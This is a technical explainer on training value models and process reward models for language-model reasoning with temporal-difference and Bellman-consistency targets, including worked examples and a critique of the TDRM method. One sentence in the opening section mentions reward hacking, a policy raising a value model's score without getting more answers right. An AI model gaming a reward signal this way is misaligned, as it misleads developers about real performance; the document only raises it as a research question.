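# Temporal-difference and Bellman-consistency training of value models for language model reasoning

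## What a value model predicts and what it means for its predictions to be consistent

A language model solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning and then an answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the correct answer is known, a short program called a verifier can compare it with the model's answer and return a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Training on such rewards has become a standard way to improve how language models reason. But the reward is sparse. It arrives only once, after hundreds or thousands of tokens, and doesn't indicate which of them made the answer right or wrong.

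A value model takes the question and the reasoning written so far and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the unfinished solution is to end in a correct answer. Developers use these estimates to choose among continuations during generation, and to assign credit to individual tokens or steps when they train the language model.

Successive estimates for one solution all predict the same final event, so they must be consistent with each other. An estimate of 0.6 now is compatible with 0.9 after a good next step and 0.2 after a bad one, but the possible next estimates, weighted by how often the language model takes each step, must average 0.6. Temporal-difference training uses this requirement as a learning signal. It is still unclear how much more consistent this training makes value models. A language model in training may also raise the score it gets from a value model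 without getting more answers right, which is called reward hacking, and it is unclear whether a more consistent value model is harder to exploit in this way.

### Reasoning as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task by its states, actions, transitions between states, and rewards. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to text in the usual way. The state is the prefix, meaning the question and everything written so far. The action is the next token, and the policy, the rule that picks actions, is the language model. Transitions are deterministic because each one appends the chosen token to the prefix. The verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0 when the policy produces the end-of-sequence token, and all earlier rewards are zero. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same setup, except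 that each action is a whole reasoning step, such as one line of the solution. Neither paper discounts rewards, so a correct answer counts in full however long the policy took to reach it.

A single reward at the end is common but not required. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) gives every token a reward equal to the logarithm of the ratio of a target policy's probability for that token to the trained policy's probability. The definitions below apply unchanged to such per-token rewards.

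The value V(s) of a prefix s is the expected total reward when a given policy continues from s. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, V(s) is the probability of success. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the policy first takes action a, which can be a token or a step, and then continues. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better that action is than the policy's average choice at s. Since appending text is deterministic and no reward comes before the end, Q(s, a) equals the value of the next prefix s′, and the advantage is the change in value, V(s′) − V(s).

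Suppose the policy begins its solution to a question with step A half the time and with step B the other half. Solutions that begin with A end correctly 80% of the time, and those that begin with B 20% of the time. The value is then 0.8 after A, 0.2 after B, and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 at the question, so step A has an advantage of +0.3 and step B has an advantage of −0.3. Li and colleagues note that the advantages along any complete solution add up to the outcome minus the starting value. For example, a solution that begins with A and ends incorrectly has advantages of +0.3 for step A and −0.8 in total for the later steps. These add up to −0.5, which is the outcome of 0 minus the starting value of 0.5.

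These values depend on the policy as much as on the text. If further training led the policy to finish B correctly 60% of the time, the value after B would rise to 0.6 even though the prefix was unchanged. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, similarly argues that the expected final score from a reward model for human preferences depends on where the continuations come from. They come from the data when the model is trained on a fixed data set, but in reinforcement learning they change with the policy. He adds that this expectation does not measure the intrinsic quality of a prefix.

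### The Bellman equation and the temporal-difference error

The averaging requirement has a standard form, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + V(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next prefix, and E is the average over the policy's choices at s. While a solution is unfinished, r is zero, so the current value equals the average value one step later. At the final token, the verifier's reward replaces the next value.

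The true values satisfy this equation by definition. A learned model's predictions, V̂, generally do not, and the temporal-difference (TD) error measures the mismatch along one sampled continuation:

δ = r + V̂(s′) − V̂(s)

The Bellman residual at s is the average of δ over all possible continuations of s. A model is Bellman consistent at s if this residual is zero. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) state this relation for decision processes in general in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, but they call the residual the "Bellman error" and give it the opposite sign. Even a perfect model can have nonzero TD errors on individual steps, so a single large TD error is not evidence that the model is wrong. In the tree, the true values produce a TD error of +0.3 whenever the policy picks A and −0.3 whenever it picks B, and these errors average to zero.

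Sutton (1988) introduced temporal-difference (TD) learning in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* and named Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as its best-known forerunner. In his example, a forecaster predicts on Monday a 50% chance of rain for Saturday, and on Tuesday a 75% chance. A conventional learner waits for Saturday's weather to correct Monday's forecast, while a TD learner raises its forecasts for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made. Using a later prediction as the target is called bootstrapping, and a parameter λ sets how much later predictions replace the final outcome in the target.

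Statisticians call this condition the martingale property. A person who expects to be more confident tomorrow has a reason to be more confident today, so the direction of a rational reasoner's next change of mind should be unpredictable. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test this on the written reasoning of language models. A second model rates how strongly the text commits to a claim before and after the reasoning, and a regression checks whether the initial rating predicts the change. It often did, across models and domains, and the reasoning tended to push further in the direction it had started. The test also applies to a value model's predictions, because if they change predictably as the text grows, the earlier ones were wrong. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025) derives the condition from calibration, since a classifier whose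 probabilities are right for every prefix of a text must also be temporally consistent.

### Reward models, critics and the two meanings of a step score

Several kinds of model score reasoning, and their names overlap. An outcome reward model scores a complete solution by whether it reaches the correct answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step. *R-PRM* (2025) describes both this way and adds that human step labels are scarce and expensive. A critic is a token-level value model trained alongside the policy during reinforcement learning.

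Not every algorithm uses a critic. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, and it clips the update to remove the incentive for large policy changes in a single round. It computes the advantages using a critic trained alongside the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several solutions to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a solution gets the result as its advantage. In the tree, GRPO therefore penalizes step A whenever the solution goes wrong later, even though A was the better first step.

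A PRM's score for a step can be read as a judgment of whether the step is correct or as a prediction of whether the solution will eventually succeed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the term PRM for models that do the first and call models that do the second value models. Other papers use the term more loosely. A footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges both senses before settling on step correctness, while *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the process reward as the probability of a correct final answer given the prefix. According to *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), current PRM scores are often too high when read as this probability.

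A step's score can disagree with its correctness in either direction. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates a wrong step that gets a high score because the policy later corrects the error, and a correct step that gets a low score because the policy makes a mistake afterwards. Step B in the A/B tree may be a sound but laborious approach that this policy usually fails to finish.

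Values and correctness labels also behave differently over time. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes by correctness and counts every extension of an erroneous prefix as erroneous too, so a label can't recover after an error the way a value can. A perfect judge of correctness therefore violates the Bellman equation. Suppose the reasoning so far has no errors, so its label is 1, and the policy has a 10% chance of making its first mistake in the next step. The average label after that step is 0.9, an expected change of −0.1 where the Bellman equation requires zero. The expected label falls in this way at every error-free prefix where the policy might make a mistake in the next step. Training a model of step correctness to be Bellman-consistent therefore trains it to predict something other than correctness.

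Common labeling practice blurs the distinction further. To label steps without human annotators, Zhang and colleagues had a language model complete the solution eight times from each step. The "soft" label is the share of completions that are correct, which estimates the step's value. The "hard" label is positive if at least one of the eight is correct. In the tree, B's soft label averages 0.2, but its hard label is positive with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, about 83%. A and B differ by 0.6 in value, yet both usually get positive hard labels.

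The same study compared PRMs trained on different targets. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution, a PRM trained on about 264,000 human-labeled samples reached an average F1 score of 56.5, while one trained on 860,000 samples labeled through completions reached 40.1. The order reversed when the task was to pick the best of eight finished solutions, where the human-labeled PRM scored 64.9% and the completion-labeled one 65.9%. Each model did better than the other on the task closer to its labels, but the second gap is small and neither model beat a majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%).

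### Consistency, smoothness and accuracy

Three properties of a value model are easy to confuse. A model is consistent if the expected change in its output from one prefix to the next is zero, smooth if the actual changes are small, and accurate if its outputs match the true values. Three evaluators for the A/B tree show how these properties differ. The first outputs the true values, the second outputs 0.5 for every unfinished prefix, and the third outputs 0.9 at the question and the true values afterwards.

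| Evaluator | Output at question / after A / after B | Residual at question | Residual after A / after B | Mean squared change over the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.5 / 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.09 |
| Constant | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | +0.3 / −0.3 | 0 |
| High start | 0.9 / 0.8 / 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 / 0 | 0.25 |

The constant evaluator is the smoothest of the three. Its residual is zero until the outcome arrives, and it is calibrated in the ordinary sense, since half of the prefixes it scores 0.5 succeed. But it is useless because it cannot distinguish A from B. Its error appears only at the last transition, when solutions through A succeed more often than predicted and solutions through B succeed less often.

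The evaluator with the high start is inconsistent at the first step. Its output drops by 0.1 if the policy takes A and by 0.7 if it takes B, an average change of −0.4. But the error at the question shifts both advantages by the same amount, so A still leads B by 0.6, and this evaluator is as good as the true values for choosing between the two steps. In this tree, the evaluator with the larger residual at the question is the more useful one.

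Most tokens in a response are filler, as Nikulkov observes, so a value model's predictions should usually change smoothly. Sharp changes at every token would be mostly noise. But a prediction should change sharply when a step greatly changes the chance of success. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, give an example in which a solution correctly derives sin² x = 0 for one case and then claims that x = 0 is the only solution. They sampled many continuations before and after the claim, and the success rate fell by 0.992. An accurate prediction would fall by the same amount, but the PPO critic they examined predicted a change of +0.036, which is smooth but misses the mistake. Across examples, the sign of the critic's predicted changes agreed with that of the sampled changes 50.34% of the time at the start of training and 45.91% at the end, no better than chance.

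Training a model to make small changes between outputs can also move it away from the true values. Suppose training adjusts all the outputs in the tree together to minimize the average squared changes from question to step and from step to outcome. Nikulkov derives a formula by which each intermediate output then settles halfway between the output before it and the expected output after it. For the tree, this gives 0.65 after A and 0.35 after B, instead of the correct 0.8 and 0.2. The summed squared change is 0.205 for these outputs and 0.25 for both the true evaluator and the constant one, so the measure does not distinguish the best evaluator from the useless one.

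Nikulkov's remedy is to hold the later prediction fixed as a target and adjust only the earlier one. Working backwards from the end shows that the penalty is then minimized when the prediction at every prefix equals the true expectation. He still calls this penalty "smoothness", which is slightly misleading because its ideal solution keeps every justified jump. The penalty's weight matters a good deal in practice. He tested this penalty alone on a preference reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. A weight of 3 raised accuracy in comparing half-finished responses from 53.4% to 82.1%, while accuracy on complete responses fell from 92.6% to 91.5%. A weight of 10 gave 76.7% on half-finished responses and 87.3% on complete ones. The average squared change between neighboring tokens was 0.01 at both weights, so he could not have detected the lower accuracy from that number alone.

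If a value model is consistent at every prefix and correct on finished solutions, all its predictions are accurate. The verifier fixes the value of every finished solution. At prefixes one step from the end, a consistent model's outputs are averages of these correct values, so they are correct too. The same reasoning applies two steps from the end, and so on back to the question. Nikulkov proves this by backward induction, and Fujimoto and colleagues give the general counterpart for discounted rewards, which is that the Bellman error is zero at every state and action if and only if every value is correct.

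If the endings are left out, consistency no longer guarantees correct values. An evaluator that swaps the values of the two branches, with 0.5 at the question, 0.2 after A and 0.8 after B, has a residual of zero at the question but would steer every search into the worse branch. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if a data set lacks even one relevant transition, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the remaining transitions. They also point out that value errors of the same sign cancel in the Bellman error. Adding 1 to every value leaves a Bellman error of only 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, or 0.01 at the common setting of 0.99. Reasoning tasks usually have γ = 1, so a uniform offset produces no Bellman error until the verifier's reward comes in.

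Small residuals are weak evidence that a value model is accurate, for a related reason. The TD errors along one solution sum to the outcome minus the first prediction, because the intermediate predictions cancel. On average, the model's error at a prefix therefore equals the sum of the residuals after it. Residuals of mixed sign may offset each other. If they all have the same sign, a residual of 0.0001 per token, far too small to notice in any single prediction, adds up to 0.4 over a solution of 4,000 tokens, which is as large as the high-start evaluator's error at the question.

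## Choosing the training target: final outcomes, the model's own later predictions, or a mixture

Training a value model on a sampled solution moves its prediction at each prefix part of the way towards a target. The obvious target is the solution's final outcome, 1 if correct and 0 if not. Another target, based on the Bellman equation, is the model's own prediction a little later in the same solution. Many methods mix the two.

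### The update rules

Suppose a solution passes through the prefixes s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the verifier gives it the reward R at the end. All the methods share one rule, in which the step size α is a small positive number:

V̂(sₜ) ← V̂(sₜ) + α · [target − V̂(sₜ)]

With no discount and no reward before the end, the targets are:

| Method | Target for the prediction at sₜ |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | R |
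| One-step TD | V̂(sₜ₊₁), or R if the solution ends at the next step |
| n-step TD | V̂(sₜ₊ₙ), or R if the solution ends within n steps |
| TD(λ) | V̂(sₜ) + δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + … up to the end |

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, gives the Monte Carlo and one-step rules, and *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives the TD(λ) target for language models. Each δ is the TD error at that step. If λ is 0, only the first TD error remains, which gives the one-step target. If λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the target is R. For values in between, the target is a weighted average of all the n-step targets, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step.

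Take a solution with four prefixes, at which the model predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, and suppose the final answer is correct.

| | First prefix | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prediction | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| TD error | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Monte Carlo target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-step target | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Two-step target | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
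| TD(λ) target, λ = 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1 |

The λ targets are easiest to compute backward from the last one, which is the outcome, 1. Each earlier target is 0.2 times the next prediction plus 0.8 times the next target, so the third is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94, the second is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.81, and the first is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.77.

The methods differ most at the second prefix. With a step size of 0.1, Monte Carlo raises the prediction from 0.6 to 0.64, while one-step TD lowers it to 0.57. Which update is better depends on why the model predicted 0.3 at the third prefix. If the policy had just made a bad move and later recovered by luck, 0.3 was a fair estimate and the second prediction should come down. If the model misjudged a good step, one-step TD moves the second prediction toward a mistaken value. We can't tell from a single solution which of these happened.

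### Bias, variance and the length of the solution

A Monte Carlo target, the outcome of a solution sampled from the policy, is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the value at every prefix of that solution. At the start of the A/B tree, where the true value is 0.5, this target is either 0 or 1 and has a variance of 0.25. A one-step target computed from the true values is either 0.8 or 0.2 there and has a variance of 0.09.

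That lower variance is useful only if the later predictions are right. Suppose the model outputs 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B, both too high. The one-step targets at the question then average 0.7 instead of 0.5, and sampling more solutions doesn't remove this bias. It shrinks only as the later predictions improve, which they usually do before the earlier ones, because prefixes near the end already show most of the solution.

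Both problems depend on length. If the predictions are accurate, their squared changes along a solution add up on average to the variance of the outcome, which is 0.25 in this example. If the variance is spread evenly, the prediction typically changes by 0.16 per step over ten reasoning steps, or by 0.008 per token over 4,000 tokens. To measure such a change from outcomes alone, a developer would compare the success rates of completions from two neighboring prefixes. Reducing the standard error to the size of the change takes about 20 completions from each prefix in the ten-step case and about 8,000 for single tokens.

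So outcomes are a very noisy guide to the effect of one token, which favors bootstrapping. But bootstrapping gets riskier over long solutions, because small errors of the same sign in the one-step targets add up from token to token. The noise in a Monte Carlo target doesn't grow with length when the only reward is a single right-or-wrong score.

The effect of a given λ also depends on how much of the solution remains. The outcome's weight in the target for a given prefix is λ raised to the number of remaining steps minus one. At λ = 0.99, this weight is about 0.91 with ten steps to go, so the target is nearly Monte Carlo. Early in a long reasoning solution, with 4,000 tokens to go, the weight is below 10⁻¹⁷, and the target is almost entirely bootstrapped from the model's own predictions over the next few hundred tokens.

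Bootstrapped targets also make a low training loss weak evidence of accuracy, because they contain the model's previous predictions. A model that barely changes can match them closely and still predict outcomes badly. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) point this out in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. At λ = 0.99, their critic soon explained nearly all the variance in its targets while training remained unstable. Monte Carlo targets made training steadier.

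### Averaging several completions

Developers can reduce the noise in a Monte Carlo target without bootstrapping by sampling several completions from the same prefix and averaging their outcomes. The average of k completions is an unbiased estimate of the prefix's value under the policy that generates them, and its variance is k times smaller than that of a single outcome. At a prefix with a true value of 0.5, eight completions give a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.5 for one. Halving that error to 0.09 takes 32 completions.

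Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Math-Shepherd* to train a process reward model without human labels. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game program judges a position by playing on from it. They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two language models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A third model, LLemma-7B, then wrote eight completions from every step. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 labeled solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 270,000 to harder competition problems from MATH.

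Math-Shepherd defined both soft and hard labels but trained on the hard ones for convenience, because a standard language-modeling pipeline could then predict one of two special tokens, for "has potential" and "no potential". The hard label discards most of the information from the extra samples, because it treats one success in eight the same as eight in eight.

Even so, the labels were useful. A 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and the step-labeled model's choices among them were correct on 44.5% of the problems. A model trained only on whole-solution outcomes scored 40.4%, and a majority vote scored 39.4%. This compares two kinds of Monte Carlo supervision, so it doesn't show how a bootstrapped model would have done.

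The method takes a lot of compute. At eight completions per step, labeling a five-step solution takes 40 completions, and labeling a data set of 440,000 such solutions takes roughly 18 million. Longer reasoning takes more compute because there are more places to label and each completion is longer. Labeling a 4,000-token solution in ten steps takes about 160,000 extra tokens, 40 times the length of the solution. Labeling every token in the same way would take about 64 million.

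Completions also measure the success rate of whichever model writes them. In Math-Shepherd, LLemma-7B completed solutions that other models had begun, so a step was labeled good if LLemma-7B could reach the correct answer from there. The original model's chance of success from that step can be different, and the difference can be even larger for a policy that reinforcement learning has since changed.

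### Why bootstrapping gains less from text

The usual statistical argument for TD learning assumes that different paths lead to the same state. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) gives the example of a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all of which lead to the same checkout page. Monte Carlo estimates the sales from each version using only the visitors who saw it. TD uses visitors from all 100 versions to estimate how often people at the checkout buy, then multiplies this by the share of each version's visitors who reach the checkout. TD's estimate is much less noisy if few visitors reach the checkout and few of those buy.

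In a simulated process with five states per layer and 120 steps, the mean squared error of TD's value estimates was about five times smaller than Monte Carlo's. The error in estimating the difference in value between two states, which matters most for assigning credit, was up to 100 times smaller. Cheikhi and Russo also prove that, with enough data, the ratio between the two methods' errors depends only on how much the paths from different starting states overlap in later states. If the paths share no states before the end, the two methods give identical estimates, so the ratio is 1.

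Text is a case of this kind because a prefix contains every token that led to it, so only one history can produce it. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (Siboni, 2026) contrasts this with a robot arm, which can reach the same position through many different movements. The paper notes that each prefix still has only one history when a tool inserts unpredictable output, because the context records that output too. The possible prefixes therefore form a tree whose branches never rejoin.

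We can check this consequence on ten solutions from the A/B tree. Suppose six begin with A, and five of those are correct. The other four begin with B, and one of those is correct.

| Estimate | After A | After B | At the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 5/6 = 0.83 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| One-step TD, trained to convergence | 5/6 = 0.83 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.60 |

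The estimates agree because every solution that reaches A also passed through the question. TD weights the A estimate by how often A occurred in the batch, which gives the plain average of outcomes. The same argument works backwards through a tree of any depth, and for any n or λ. The choice of sampled target therefore doesn't affect the result when each prefix has its own table entry, the batch of solutions from the current policy is fixed, and training runs to convergence. Both methods also have the same sampling error, because their estimates miss the question's true value of 0.50 by the same amount.

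Any difference in practice must come from breaking one of those conditions, and real training breaks them all.

After a few hundred tokens, a prefix will usually occur in only one solution, so a table would store that solution's outcome and be no use for scoring new ones. A neural network instead gives similar scores to prefixes it represents similarly, which brings back a form of merging. Suppose that every solution in the batch writes the same equation after its first step, and that the network outputs the same number at that point whether the solution began with A or B. That number will be about 0.60, the overall success rate. One-step TD then trains the predictions after A and after B towards 0.60 as well. If success depends only on the equation, this is a better estimate than 0.83 after A and 0.25 after B. But in the A/B tree the first step does affect success, and one-step TD would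 erase the difference between these two predictions, while Monte Carlo targets would preserve it.

Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a learned representation should balance these two effects. The right balance may vary within a single task. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) argues that TD works better in some regions of the state space and Monte Carlo in others. In mathematics, TD might help where solutions reach the same intermediate result by different routes, and might hurt where an early mistake can't be seen in the latest lines.

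One-step TD moves the outcome back only one prefix per round if the targets stay fixed during the round, so stopping training early can leave the early predictions unaffected by the outcome. If every prediction starts at 0.5, a correct solution with four prefixes changes only the fourth prediction in the first round, and the first prediction doesn't change until the fourth round. Monte Carlo changes all four in the first round. With 4,000 tokens and no generalization between prefixes, one-step TD would need 4,000 rounds to change the first prediction. In their controlled tests, Qi and colleagues make a single pass over each batch before collecting new solutions, so this delay is a practical concern. Generalization between prefixes can shorten it, and so can a larger n or λ.

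**Data from another policy.** Suppose training has changed the policy so that it now picks A 80% of the time, but the ten solutions come from the old policy. The true value at the question is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Monte Carlo and ordinary one-step TD both still output 0.60 because they estimate the old policy's value. Bootstrapping alone doesn't fix this, but it makes a correction easier. One-step TD can replace the batch frequencies at the question with the current policy's known probabilities, which gives 0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.72.

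To correct a Monte Carlo target for a change in policy, a developer must multiply the outcome by the product, over all remaining tokens, of the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Siboni notes that the variance of this product's logarithm grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so the variance of the product itself grows exponentially. If each token adds 0.001 to the variance of the logarithm, 4,000 tokens add 4. If the logarithm is roughly normally distributed, 100 weighted solutions then hold about as much information as two unweighted ones. Over ten tokens, the loss of information would be only 1%.

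### Frozen targets and the double-sampling problem

In a bootstrapped loss such as (V̂(s′) − V̂(s))², both predictions depend on the model's parameters. Most methods, including Nikulkov's penalty, treat V̂(s′) as a constant when computing the gradient, so training changes only the earlier prediction. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a semi-gradient. Qi and colleagues also compute the targets from a frozen copy of the critic's parameters, so the targets stay fixed during an update.

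The semi-gradient treats the two predictions differently because the later one is based on more of the solution. Consider the evaluator that outputs 0.9 at the question and the true values, 0.8 and 0.2, after A and B. The semi-gradient lowers the 0.9 and has no direct effect on the others. Minimizing the squared Bellman residual directly also lowers the 0.9, but it raises the 0.8 and the 0.2, although both are already correct. Only training on the outcomes at the end of the solutions moves them back toward their true values.

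The semi-gradient has weaker theoretical support because it isn't the gradient of any fixed loss. Cheikhi and Russo recall that researchers in the 1990s found cases where TD diverged. They add that even when TD converges with an approximate value function, the main guarantee is for a solution with a larger mean squared error than Monte Carlo's. Minimizing the squared residual directly avoids the divergence problem because it is ordinary gradient descent on a fixed loss.

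But estimating that loss is harder than it looks. The residual is the average TD error over possible next prefixes, and the loss is the square of this average. Squaring the TD error from a single sample gives something else:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

With the true values in the A/B tree, δ is +0.3 or −0.3, so its square is 0.09 even though the residual is zero. Training on the squared TD error with gradients through both predictions therefore penalizes a model for the real difference between A and B. This smoothing pulls the correct outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.65 and 0.35.

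We can fix this by drawing two independent next steps from the same prefix and multiplying their TD errors. In the tree, the product is +0.09 when the two samples agree and −0.09 when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the product averages zero, which is the correct value. Training likewise gets an unbiased gradient by using one sample to estimate the residual and the other to estimate the residual's gradient. The need for two independent samples is called the double-sampling problem.

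Needing an extra sample of the next state is a serious obstacle for a robot, which usually can't return to exactly the same state to try again. A language model can restart from any stored prefix, so the extra sample requires only generating one more token or step and running the value model again. With action values, plain text doesn't need the extra sample, because the chosen token fully determines the next prefix. Methods that read values from the policy's logits take advantage of this. If the action is a call to a tool with unpredictable output, the next prefix is random and the extra sample is needed again.

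### Matching the target to the task

For solutions of about ten steps, averaging the outcomes of completions from each step is the most direct way to measure that step's value, if the developer has enough compute for several times the original amount of generation. This also works with old data, because the current policy can complete prefixes from any source, and the labels then describe the current policy. Soft labels are better if the model is meant to predict values.

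If each question has only one solution and it runs to thousands of tokens, sampling completions at every token is infeasible. In that case, if the solutions are recent, the plain outcome is the safest target because it needs no extra computation and early errors in the value model can't feed back into its own training. Its noise averages out over many questions to the extent that the network generalizes between them. Venkatraman and colleagues train their value models this way, with λ = 1.

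Bootstrapping also needs no extra generation, since it only uses predictions at prefixes the policy has already written. It helps most when the later predictions are good, when outcomes are too scarce to average out the noise, or when the data come from an older policy and the method corrects for the difference one step at a time. For long solutions, a mixture should keep λ very close to 1, or raise it with length so that the outcome has a fixed share of the target. Qi and colleagues raise it with length when computing the policy's advantages, using λ = 1 − 1/(0.4L) for a response of L tokens. At 4,000 tokens this gives λ = 0.9994 and the outcome has a weight of about 8% at the first token, compared with almost none at λ = 0.99.

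## Training a process reward model with temporal-difference targets

An ordinary PRM learns to match each step's correctness label separately, so a correct third step gets a target of 1 regardless of how the model scores the fourth. In *TDRM* (2025), Zhang, Cai and colleagues proposed training on temporal-difference targets instead, so that the model's score for a later step helps set the target for an earlier one. They wanted smoother scores and reported gains both in choosing among finished solutions and in reinforcement learning. But under the published formula, the later score rarely affects the target, and the main reinforcement-learning comparison changes more than how the PRM was trained.

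### How TDRM turns step labels into targets

TDRM starts from step-by-step solutions that carry a correctness label for every step. It converts each label into a reward whose size also depends on length. A correct step earns between 1 and 2, and an incorrect step between −10 and 0. The target for step t then combines the rewards of n steps with the model's prediction after them:

target(sₜ) = clamp[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV̂(sₜ₊ₙ)]

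V̂ is the model's output on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is a discount factor that shrinks later terms. The clamp sets totals below 0 to 0 and totals above 1 to 1. If the solution ends before step t + n, the target contains only the remaining rewards. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between prediction and target, so the model learns the average target for prefixes it doesn't distinguish.

With these rewards, a prefix's value is no longer its probability of success. At γ = 0.8, an infinite sequence of correct steps, each earning a reward of 1, would have a value of 5. The clamp reduces this to 1, which also removes most of the later prediction's influence.

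We can see this by computing some targets with n = 1 and γ = 0.8, the discount Zhang, Cai and colleagues use in a worked example.

| Step | Reward | Next prediction | Total before the clamp | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, lowest reward | 1 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Correct, highest reward | 2 | 0.9 | 2.72 | 1 |
| Incorrect, lowest reward | −10 | 0.9 | −9.28 | 0 |
| Incorrect | −1 | 0.9 | −0.28 | 0 |
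| Incorrect | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Incorrect, highest reward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Incorrect, highest reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A correct step earns at least 1 and the discounted prediction can't be negative, so every correct step has a target of exactly 1, the same as in an ordinary PRM. For an incorrect step, the next prediction can affect the target only if the reward is above −0.8 and the prediction is high enough to outweigh the penalty. After an error, a reasonable model might predict 0.1 for the next step, in which case the reward would have to be above −0.08.

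If the rewards of incorrect steps were spread evenly from −10 to 0, at least 92% of them would get a target of 0, again as in an ordinary PRM. More incorrect steps would get a bootstrapped target if many rewards were close to zero. In either case, one-step TDRM amounts to ordinary label training with softer targets for some incorrect steps.

The written description and the formula also disagree about how the reward depends on length. On one reading, at the short end of the length range a correct step earns 2 and an incorrect step earns −10, while at the long end they earn 1 and 0. The other reading swaps the two ends. With n = 1, the choice of reading doesn't affect correct steps, because the clamp gives them all a target of 1. But incorrect steps can get a bootstrapped target only where the penalty is close to 0, so the reading determines whether this happens at the short end or the long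 end.

The worked example matches neither reading. Zhang, Cai and colleagues take two successive steps scored 0.4999 and 0.4997 and update the first score to 0.4999 + 0.8 × 0.4997 = 0.8997. They use the step's own score in place of the formula's reward, although 0.4999 lies outside both reward ranges. The formula would give a target of 1 if the step is correct and at most 0.40 if it is incorrect. The example's rule could also never lower a score, because it always adds to the current one.

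When n is greater than 1, the labels of later steps enter the target directly. For example, if n = 3 and a correct step that earns 1.5 is followed by two incorrect steps that earn −5 each, the discounted rewards add up to 1.5 − 4 − 3.2 = −5.7, so the target is 0 even though the step itself is correct. If the next two steps are also correct, the target is 1. Averaged over many solutions, the target for a correct step is then roughly the chance that the policy gets through the next two steps without a heavily penalized error. Unlike an ordinary step label, this target carries information about later steps, but that information comes almost entirely from their labels. The model's own prediction has a weight of 0.8³ = 0.512 and matters only when the rewards leave the total near the range from 0 to 1.

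TDRM also has a TD(λ) variant, which mixes look-ahead lengths. It works with logits, the model's raw outputs before the sigmoid function maps them to the range from 0 to 1. At each step of a solution, in order, the algorithm computes the TD error and adds a share of it to the logits of that step and the earlier ones. The sigmoid of each adjusted logit is the target, so this version needs no clamp, and later predictions affect the targets of correct steps too. For example, suppose a correct step has a logit of 0 and receives a reward of 1. The TD error at this step moves its target to 0.73 if the next logit is 0, and to 0.86 if the next logit is 1.

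The share that reaches an earlier step should shrink with distance, at a rate λ controls. The printed pseudocode applies this decay only to the current step, whose share is still zero at that point, so λ has no effect. But the reported accuracy changes with λ, so the experiments presumably used the standard rule, which decays the shares of all earlier steps.

### Smoother scores

To measure smoothness, Zhang, Cai and colleagues divided the change in score between neighboring steps by a measure of the distance between the steps, and averaged the result. This average was 0.3331 for an ordinary PRM and 18% lower, at 0.2741, for TDRM. The mean TD error fell by 38%, from 0.281 to 0.174. They calculated the smoothness measure on 1,000 solutions from the PRM training data, so it does not show how the models behave on new problems. The distance is based on the cosine similarity of the model's internal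 representations, so training can also change the measure by moving those representations.

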